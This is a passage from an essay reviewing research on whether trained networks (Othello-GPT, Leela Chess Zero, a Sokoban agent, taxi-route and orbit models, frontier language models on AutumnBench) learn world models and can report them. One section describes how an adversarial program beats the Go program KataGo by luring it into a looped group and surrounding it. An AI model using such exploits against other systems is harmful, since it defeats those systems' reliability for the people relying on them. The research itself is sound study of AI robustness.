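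The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues chose one square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black, and then had the network predict legal moves. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network was evidently calculating legal moves from something like a board, since it could not have learned which moves are legal on an impossible board by copying its training games.

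Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Let m be +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can add m and t in any proportion but cannot multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. When Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

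This is the same mistake that psychologists made when they asked about grammars and their participants had learned letter pairs. The better question also gave a simpler intervention, which was to add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

x′ = x + αw

Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing one left 0.02.

### Many small rules

Othello-GPT appears to rely heavily on separate rules for separate places on the board, whereas a person who learns the rule about trapped discs can apply it to any row or to a larger board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that other researchers had found. One neuron responds when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right,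 because such a move often captures discs along that row. But the neuron responds regardless of who owns the discs, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network presumably correct the error.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting, for each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict its activity. The questions predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe, but the network can often still predict the move without them.

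The network doesn't always need the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. When few empty squares remain, most of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it seems to use both methods. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats such evidence as showing a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour.

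A collection of local rules can still be a world model in the sense used here, because one can compute the next board from it. Unlike a general rule, though, it may not cover an arrangement of discs that never came up in training.

Later work mostly extends these results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for a common structure behind the separate directions that linear probes find. It tests this structure by altering the network's internal board and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned several versions of the game at once. For one pair of versions, the two sets of probe weights were only moderately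 similar, yet either set could be used to alter the network's internal board in the other version about as well as that version's own weights. Comparing probe weights is therefore a poor way to tell whether a network uses two encodings in the same way.

### Equal rewards and unequal knowledge

The exploring agents that Das and colleagues studied could succeed while knowing much less than Othello-GPT, whose task required it to track the board. Each room held up to 20 objects, drawn from 50 shapes and 10 colours, and the rewards for visiting them reset once the agent had visited them all. The agent saw only what was in front of it, and each round lasted 30 seconds.

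One agent learned from reward alone, and two also learned to predict what they would see next. The matching agent learned to tell the true future view from false ones, while the image-generating agent learned to produce the future view. Das and colleagues trained a probe, which they call a decoder, to give one-word answers to questions in English using the agent's internal state at the end of a round. They kept this training from changing the agent, so the decoder could only use what the agent had already stored. For comparison, they also trained a decoder that received only the question, and an agent that learned from the questions as well as the reward.

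The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for five of the nine types of question.

| What the decoder could draw on | All questions | Shape | Colour | Is there one? | Number of a given colour | Colour of a nearby object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 29 | 4 | 10 | 63 | 24 | 9 |
| Reward-only agent | 31 | 4 | 10 | 54 | 38 | 9 |
| Matching agent | 32 | 6 | 8 | 64 | 39 | 10 |
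| Image-generating agent | 60 | 72 | 81 | 72 | 57 | 59 |
| Agent trained on the questions | 63 | 96 | 81 | 60 | 57 | 72 |

All the exploring agents earned high rewards and visited every object more than once, so each had a chance to see the answers. The two predictive agents earned the most, so the fairest comparison is between them. The decoder answered 72% of shape questions from one and 6% from the other, which shows that agents can do equally well at a task while knowing different amounts about their surroundings.

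The decoder could count objects of a given colour better with the reward-only agent's internal state than without it (38% against 24%). This may be because the state reflects roughly how many objects the room contains, which would help with counting questions even if the agent stored no colours.

A weak decoder might have missed information that was there, so Das and colleagues also tried running decoders for more steps. This improved results with the image-generating agent, up to 12 steps, but didn't help with the reward-only agent. The results also held in a second simulated room. To check that the decoder hadn't just memorized answers, they withheld certain combinations, such as blue tables, from its training, though it saw other blue things and other tables. It still answered questions about the missing combinations well above chance.

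The image-generating agent encodes the colour of the chair, but exploration doesn't require it. Das and colleagues never changed the stored information to see whether the agent would explore differently, so their experiment doesn't show that the agent uses the colour when it moves.

### Chess concepts and future moves

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath and colleagues tested whether it had still learned human chess concepts. They trained linear probes at every layer, and at many points in AlphaZero's training, to predict concepts such as king safety and mobility, taken from the chess program Stockfish, and 116 more specific concepts of their own. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the raw position. These concepts appeared at about the same early point in training, when the network's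 choice of moves also changed rapidly.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from sets of human concepts. Early in training, material (the value of the pieces on the board) was the main predictor, while king safety and mobility became important much later. They note that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so AlphaZero could encode king safety as people describe it but choose its moves using something else that usually accompanies it.

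In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went further by intervening in a network's computation. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally searches through future positions with the help of a network. They removed the search and examined only the network that proposes moves, which still plays very well. At every layer, this network has a separate list of numbers, its activations, for each of the 64 squares.

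In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on its activations for h4, even though nothing moves there this turn. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed run into the original run and measured how far the correct move's probability fell.

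Most changes to a position would affect almost everything in the network, so the researchers tried many small changes and kept those that greatly affected the full network's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. Such changes are likely to matter only to a player that looks further ahead.

Across about 22,500 difficult puzzles, replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 at the tenth layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the squares where the player's pieces would land on the first and second moves, produced an average reduction of only 0.55. One component of the network often carries information from the second move's square to the first move's square. Setting just one of its numbers to zero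 reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

These puzzles were unusually hard, and Jenner and colleagues kept only those that the network solved, so the figures don't describe its play in general. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks ahead to the player's own moves two and three turns later, though the evidence for the most distant move was weak and the results varied greatly with the type of position. When a position had two good lines of play, interfering with the squares of one often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. Probes could also recover some information about the opponent's replies, but replacing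 the activations for those squares had little direct effect. The network therefore encodes some information about the replies but hasn't been shown to use it.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined these by converting the activations at each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. They found 8,648 hard puzzles, nearly half of them forced checkmates, in which the right move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end.

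The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The squares of future moves still had an outsized effect on the correct move's probability, and probes could still read the later move up to 79% of the time. The final layers then replaced the solution, usually with a quieter move. The network also estimates who is winning, and in 97% of cases it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after its chosen move. Comparing its estimates for the two resulting positions would therefore give a better answer than asking it for a move.

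Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but not in puzzles that call for a sacrifice. When they altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. This is good evidence that caution suppresses the solutions, but weaker evidence that the network had already found them. In a general collection of puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and a network that plays more boldly will find more sacrifices even if it looks no further ahead. The case that the network finds solutions and then discards them therefore rests mainly on the tests of look-ahead.

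Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar failure in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to one pawn's defensive role, though this explanation is based on a single position.

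Failing at a task doesn't show that a network lacks the information the task needs. In these puzzles, information can influence a network's output, and even be enough to solve the problem, without determining its answer. This gives some reason to doubt that an agent will report what it knows.

### Plans in an agent trained without a model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about capable agents, but it doesn't apply to Sokoban because it requires that an agent can always return to an earlier state. Skilled play might still require predicting the results of a push, but the theorem can't establish that.

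Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations of a Sokoban agent that had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 parameters and used only the activations for its own square, but it did far better than a similar probe that received the same square of the raw puzzle.

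These predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Over successive rounds of computation, the agent extends the paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, it starts planning a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering its activations to insert that plan. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with more time to compute.

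An agent can therefore learn to predict the effects of its actions even if nobody trains it to make predictions. The contrast with Das's reward-only agent probably comes from the tasks. An agent can collect rewards while exploring without storing the colours of objects, but an agent playing Sokoban soon gets stuck if it ignores where a box will end up. The probes in Bush's experiment decode the agent's upcoming actions and their effects. They don't show whether the agent could predict the result of a push it never considered.

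### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

A program can also play well without knowing something that seems essential to the game. In Go, players place stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, so players have to judge which groups are in danger. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, usually judges this extremely well.

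*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a group that closes into a loop, then surrounds the loop. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it's too late to save the group. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

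KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still worked. One won 65% of games against a program released in December 2023, and another won 56% against the May 2024 program, which examined 65,536 positions per move. Humans can easily handle the shapes involved.

KataGo probably misjudges these groups, rather than detecting the danger and discarding it as Leela discards some checkmates. Leela's full program recovers the discarded moves when it searches long enough, while KataGo's errors persisted through enormous searches. Someone who understood capture as a general rule would count the empty points around a loop as they would around any other shape. KataGo may instead have learned ways of judging groups that work for the shapes from ordinary games. That would resemble Othello-GPT's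 local rules, though the defeats alone can't show what the network computes.

Here the first premise of the four-step argument fails for one fact. KataGo could win nearly all its games without judging loops correctly, so its wins were not evidence that it could judge them correctly.

### Whether the agent or the decoder has the knowledge

When Das's decoder answers that the green object is a chair, it isn't obvious whether to attribute that knowledge to the agent or the decoder. During its tour, the agent stored information that distinguishes rooms with green chairs from rooms with green tables, but it had never learned the word "chair" or what counts as an answer. The decoder had learned both from correct answers supplied by the researchers, though it could only guess without the agent's internal state.

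How much credit an agent deserves for a successful decoding depends partly on how much computation the decoder does. A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, so a large enough decoder could compute the board from the list without Othello-GPT. Successful decoding is therefore not enough to show that a system knows the board. A linear probe on Othello-GPT only computes weighted sums of the network's activations, because the network has done the rest of the computation.

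These cases have no sharp boundary, and the answer can change with the question. The decoder got almost no information about shapes and colours from the matching agent. But when Das and colleagues trained a different network to redraw the room from above, it did better with this agent's internal state than with the reward-only agent's. The matching agent had evidently stored something about the layout that didn't help the decoder answer questions about objects.

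Interventions avoid much of this problem. The probe tells the researchers which activations to change, but the resulting move comes from the agent itself. If Othello-GPT predicts the right moves for an altered board, the board information must already have affected its predictions before anyone trained a probe. However, these interventions test the information only in its usual role of predicting legal moves. They do not show that Othello-GPT could use the same information to say how many black discs are on the board.

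A successful probe also provides no evidence about the third premise, that the information reaches whatever produces the agent's answers, because the probe is a route that the researchers built. Researchers can read the Sokoban agent's plans with a probe, but the agent can't report them because it can output only moves. Similarly, an outsider can recover a world model from a capable agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent can report it.

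Training a probe in the usual way also requires the correct answers, which limits researchers to facts they already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero that people might not have. Nobody could label such concepts in advance, so the researchers tested whether they could be taught. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions. The sample is small, but grandmasters have little left to learn from ordinary puzzles, so their improvement suggests that the method found real concepts. The knowledge came from AlphaZero, but AlphaZero did not report it. The researchers had to find the concepts and choose the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common.

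## Predicting the environment and answering what-if questions

Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose legal moves, but the second premise of the four-step argument also requires that the information be usable for questions the agent never had to answer to succeed. Many questions people want to ask an agent are about what its actions do or would have done. These questions come in three kinds, and a system can answer one kind perfectly but be unable to answer another.

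### One ferry, three questions

A ferry crosses a river to a jetty on the north bank. During the crossing, a current that no instrument records pushes it 30 metres east or 30 metres west, each half the time. The pilot can steer straight for the jetty or aim 30 metres to either side. On clear days the pilot works out the current's direction from the ripples and aims against it, so the ferry always lands at the jetty.

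Anyone with a log of past crossings can predict where the ferry will land on the next clear day, because this requires only P(s′ | s), the probability of each next state when the pilot behaves as usual.

Suppose the ferry company orders the pilot to aim west on every crossing. The log is misleading here because every ferry in it that aimed west reached the jetty, but only because the pilot aimed west when the current ran east. Under the order, half the crossings will end 60 metres west of the jetty. Predicting this result means predicting the effect of an intervention, written P(s′ | s, do(a)), where "do" marks an action that someone imposes whatever the circumstances.

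One foggy day the pilot couldn't see the ripples, steered straight and landed 30 metres east. The current must have been running east, so it seems the ferry would have landed at the jetty if the pilot had aimed west. A counterfactual question like this changes the action but keeps the hidden disturbance ε the same. If F gives the next state from the state s, the action and the disturbance, the answer is F(s, a′, ε), where a′ is the new action. Someone who knew only the effects of interventions would give the ferry an even chance of reaching the jetty, without using the landing to infer the current's direction.

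### Why more experience may not help

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot in general answer counterfactual questions, no matter how large it is or how much data it has. For example, a ferry takes only one heading on each crossing, so no log records what the same current would have done to it on a different heading.

The answer about the foggy day seemed obvious because we assumed that the current pushes a ferry the same way on any heading. We can imagine an odd river where a ferry that turns west catches the current on its other side and moves the opposite way.

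| Current | Steered straight | Aimed west, ordinary river | Aimed west, odd river |
|---|---|---|---|
| eastward | 30 m east | at the jetty | 60 m west |
| westward | 30 m west | 60 m west | at the jetty |

On foggy days the pilot's heading doesn't depend on the current, and the logs would look the same for both rivers: ferries steered straight land 30 metres east or west of the jetty equally often, and ferries aimed west land at the jetty half the time. A model that fits these logs perfectly will make the same predictions for both rivers. But if the ferry that was steered straight and landed 30 metres east had aimed west instead, it would have reached the jetty in one river and missed it by 60 metres in the other.

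A more sophisticated model has the same problem. Some networks generate an outcome by drawing a random number and transforming it according to the action, so one could work out which number fits what happened and reuse it with another action to infer what would have happened. But *Counterfactual World Models* proves that training doesn't determine which number under one action corresponds to which number under another. Renumbering the draws separately for each action changes the counterfactual answers while leaving every prediction the same.

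What can settle the question is an additional assumption or a different kind of evidence, such as a simulator that can replay the same current. If the effects of the action and the disturbance simply add up, an ordinary model is enough:

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + (average outcome for the new action) − (average outcome for the old action)

For the foggy crossing, this gives 30 metres east plus 30 metres west minus zero, so the predicted position is the jetty. The rule is roughly right for many physical systems over short periods, because two forces need time to alter each other's effects. It fails when objects collide, or when a worn engine delivers only a fraction of the thrust the pilot asks for. The logs alone are not enough to confirm that the effects can be added, as the example of the odd river shows.

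In four simulated systems, a model explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the rule and 86–96% with it, with no retraining. In 35–69% of cases, the rule also found an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that had the true simulator but no information about what had happened found one in 14–23% of cases.

Counterfactuals can even be easier to learn than predictions. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals in reinforcement learning to separate the effect of an agent's action from luck. They find that a model that starts from the observed outcome is easier to learn than an ordinary world model when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of actions.

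A developer might ask a coding agent a counterfactual question, such as whether a different fix would have prevented last night's crash. The agent can find out if it can restore the earlier state and run that fix on the same inputs. If the crash depended on something nobody recorded, such as how busy the server was, a confident answer relies on an assumption the agent may never have tested.

When a world has no hidden disturbances and no randomness, a counterfactual question has the same answer as the corresponding question about an intervention. Street maps and board games are like this, so the impossibility proof doesn't explain a model's failure to answer questions about them.

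### Valid routes and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest", and the models learned to predict the next item. The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest when the street lengths were slightly altered, and a third on random walks.

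Between 96% and 99% of the three models' routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest. Nearly all the next turns they proposed were legal. But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map of the city. Vafa and colleagues give the example of dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions without any model of the grid.

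The researchers therefore designed two tests that cover more of the route ahead. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the model can tell which continuations are legal after one route but not after another that leads to a different situation. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. The researchers also tested the model with forced detours, replacing some of its turns with random legal ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

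| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The shortest-path model produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours and 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so at that rate roughly a third of routes would include a detour, and a single detour was apparently enough to make most of those routes invalid.

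Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

They found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random legal games, whose internal representation of the board researchers had previously read and altered, did well on both tests. A network trained on championship games did badly, and it failed immediately when forced off its preferred moves. The two networks had looked similar on older tests.

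### A driver with a good map who gets lost

A tangled map reconstructed from a model's routes doesn't prove that the model's internal map is equally bad. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a very accurate map in the random-walk model's activations. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even at intersections left out of its training.

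The model also uses this information. In 200 test cases, the researchers altered the activations to change the taxi's encoded position to another intersection, one move from its destination. The model then chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

The model's mistakes come largely from tracking the current intersection incorrectly. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger, and the model proposes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the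 compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also found that the model had usually failed the compression test for a different reason than the test's designers supposed. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that failed, the activations represented the correct shared intersection after both routes.

This is a good defence of the random-walk model, though a score of 0.69 leaves some failures unexplained. The same defence fails for the shortest-path model, which found the shortest route on 97% of trips. The researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from that model, and their probe identified the next intersection 23.5% of the time, so its map was poor. The random-walk model had an excellent map but wandered and often overshot its destination.

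The random-walk model's better map probably owes more to the kind of route it was trained on than to its much larger training set. The model trained on altered street lengths had the same architecture as the random-walk model and 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, but its map was no better overall than the shortest-path model's. Efficient routes seldom show what lies beyond a bad turn, just as a sugar-factory manager who stays on target seldom sees what an unusual workforce would produce.

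### Orbits without gravity

Another way to test whether a model can use its information to answer other questions is to train it on a few examples of a related task and see what it predicts for other cases. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a model trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

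In Newton's physics, the motion follows from a force between sun and planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to output this force, giving it 1% of the true values for orbits in our own solar system. Its other answers were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's, and in some the force didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

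The strange formulas are weak evidence, because a search program will find some formula for any set of bad answers. The poor answers are better evidence: they show that whatever the model used to predict orbits was hard to reuse for forces, which contradicts the second premise.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. Each of the 7,000 possible coordinate values had its own unrelated code, so the model had to learn from scratch which values were close together. When they used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training to make predictions more stable, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it received. With the last 100, its activations encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only the last two, they encoded the force better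 than the shape.

The network that saw more past points also predicted better. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so training for accurate prediction doesn't necessarily favour the deeper explanation. Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, so the networks may encode these quantities without using them. The difference between the networks is also one of degree, since the probes explained about 90% of the variation even in the quantity each network encoded less well.

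### Whether partial knowledge is enough

One can argue that all these models do know their environments, but only partially. Johannes Kepler knew a great deal about planets from fitting ellipses to their orbits, decades before Newton explained the ellipses with forces. In further Othello tests, Vafa and colleagues asked networks to produce the whole board. The networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so they had recovered enough of the board for their training task.

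The reply is correct, because one can compute a planet's next position from a fitted ellipse, which makes the ellipse a world model in the sense used here. But accepting the reply means we can no longer infer other knowledge from successful prediction. An ellipse fitted to the Earth's past positions is enough to predict where the Earth will be next March, but not how it would move if the sun lost half its mass.

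Users also can't see where a model's partial knowledge ends. Someone who used the shortest-path model for ordinary trips would have no warning that one blocked street could make its directions fail. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model has to test it on situations outside its usual work.

### Testing what agents learn about whole worlds

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built a test around such questions. They define an environment-level query as one whose answer depends on how the whole environment works, not on any single path through it. One example is whether an agent can get from one state to another. Formally, the query is a function that takes an environment and returns an answer.

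Their procedure, WorldTest, first lets an agent explore an environment without rewards and restart it whenever it likes. The agent then enters a modified version with a goal that it can achieve only by answering the query. Since the score depends on what the agent does, the test doesn't require it to put any rules into words. AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds with objects that move, grow or react to clicks. Each world has three tasks, making 129 in all:

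- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with part of the grid hidden and picks the correct final contents from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes partway through, and the agent must identify when.
- In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without restarting.

The researchers tested 517 people and five frontier models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. For each task, they used the 80th percentile of about 20 people's scores to represent someone making an effort. This human baseline was 90.2%. It favors the humans, because each model had only one attempt, but the gap between the baseline and the models' scores is far too large for that to explain. The models' scores were as follows, in percent.

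| Model | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24 of the 43 planning tasks and 19 of the 43 prediction tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. Planning tasks are also easier to solve by chance. Guessing gets one prediction task in six right, while an agent that pressed keys and clicked at random reached the planning goal 39.9% of the time within 1,000 steps. Only Claude Opus 4.6 beat that rate, although the models probably took far fewer steps. These results are weak evidence that models can plan in a world without being able to predict it.

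Change detection was the hardest task for nearly every model. To notice that a rule has changed, an agent has to take an action that triggers the changed rule and compare the result with what the old rule would have produced.

Many of the failures may have begun during exploration. On average, people triggered 92.5% of each world's rules at least once, while the five original models triggered between 69% and 83%. Four of the five scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. People also restarted the world and repeated their actions with a small change, as in an experiment, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. An agent can't reuse information it never collected, so a low score here doesn't show that the agent could use its information for only one purpose.

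Warrier and colleagues gave one program the exact code of every world, and it still scored below people on all three tasks. The program could simulate any action correctly, but it looked for changes by acting at random and searched for plans only up to ten steps ahead.

Some evidence from the same study supports the argument that success implies knowledge. The researchers compared these scores with results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The six models ranked in almost the same order on software repair as on masked-frame prediction (a rank correlation of 0.99), but software repair had little relationship with change detection (0.26). This doesn't show that fixing software requires prediction, because six models are very few and larger or better-trained models tend to improve at everything. Still, the software scores alone would have been a fairly good guide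 to which of these models predicted masked frames best.

### Forecasting a result without running the program

An agent can succeed at much real work by trying things and keeping what works. Agents that build machine-learning systems usually write a program, run it for up to nine hours, look at the score and revise. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict the performance of such programs without running them.

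Researchers collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks and formed 18,438 pairs. A model read the task, a report on the data and both programs, then picked the program it judged to have scored better. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. Accuracy was 56.7% with the code alone and 61.3% with the report added. A report about the wrong data gave no real improvement, so the model was using facts about the data, not just responding to extra text. It was also right more often when it was more confident.

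These forecasts are better than chance but much worse than one might expect from systems that can write working programs of this kind. When the model ranked a longer list of programs, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time, and its rankings correlated weakly with the true order (about 0.23). An agent can still find the best program without predicting which one it will be, by running the programs and keeping the one with the highest score.

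Weak forecasts can still save time. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that used them to discard unpromising programs, then ran the rest before deciding which to keep. It reached good solutions six times faster than an agent without forecasts, with scores 6% better.

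## Winning a game and stating its rules

Unlike the networks trained on Othello or Sokoban, language-model agents can both play a game and answer questions about it. Researchers can use them to test the third premise of the four-step argument, that the information guiding an agent's actions reaches whatever produces its answers. As in the experiments on people, a fair question must ask for the information that produced the success and be sensitive enough to detect it. But a language-model agent usually still has the record of what it saw in its context when it is questioned, so it may work out an answer from that record regardless of what guided its moves.

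### Choosing a weapon

HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), measures both how efficiently agents win and how well they describe each game's hidden rule. In half of the tasks, a warrior needs the right weapon to defeat a castle's guardian, and the rule links the weapon to the guardian's class and role. The agent reads accounts of earlier journeys, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and then meets a guardian whose combination of class and role the accounts don't cover. Under one rule, for example, the class "ranger" adds two to the required weapon size and the role "berserker" adds one, so only a weapon of size three will defeat a ranger berserker. In the other tasks, the rule determines extra steps, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

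An agent that picks the wrong weapon has to make the whole trip again. If there are n options and the agent succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five possible sizes, an agent scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second and 0 on the fifth. Zheng and colleagues multiplied this score by the share of tasks the agent completed. To score rule statements, they gave each model the accounts and asked it to describe the rule in its own words. Another language model graded the description as wrong, partly right or right. Its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

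Across six models and eight tasks, the correlation between how well a model described the rule and how efficiently it played was 0.54. For people it was 0.85. On the tasks with extra steps, the models' correlation was only 0.36, which is not clearly different from zero. The human figure comes from seven people, who each tried one version of each task, while each model's scores average 20 versions. This makes it weak evidence that playing well and describing the rule are more closely linked in people than in models.

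Zheng and colleagues draw attention to models that scored reasonably well on a task but almost never described its rule correctly. That could mean they had knowledge they couldn't report, but most of these scores are close to what guessing would produce. An agent that knows nothing and tries every option once in random order can expect a score of

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1)

The table compares this with the scores of models whose rule descriptions earned at most a tenth of the available marks.

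| What the agent must work out | Options | Expected score from guessing | Scores of models that could barely describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, where class decides whether role sets size or colour | 6 | 0.29 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.29, 0.30, 0.35 |
| Weapon, where one role overrides the usual rule | 4 | 0.36 | 0.25, 0.33, 0.48, 0.60 |
| Number of rituals | 3 | 0.42 | 0.31, 0.41, 0.42, 0.48 |

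Models may also copy answers from the accounts they receive. When Zheng and colleagues gave two of the models different numbers of useful accounts, scores on the first task in the table rose and then fell as accounts were added, following the chance that a weapon picked at random from those already mentioned would be right. On four other tasks, scores rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were using the rule.

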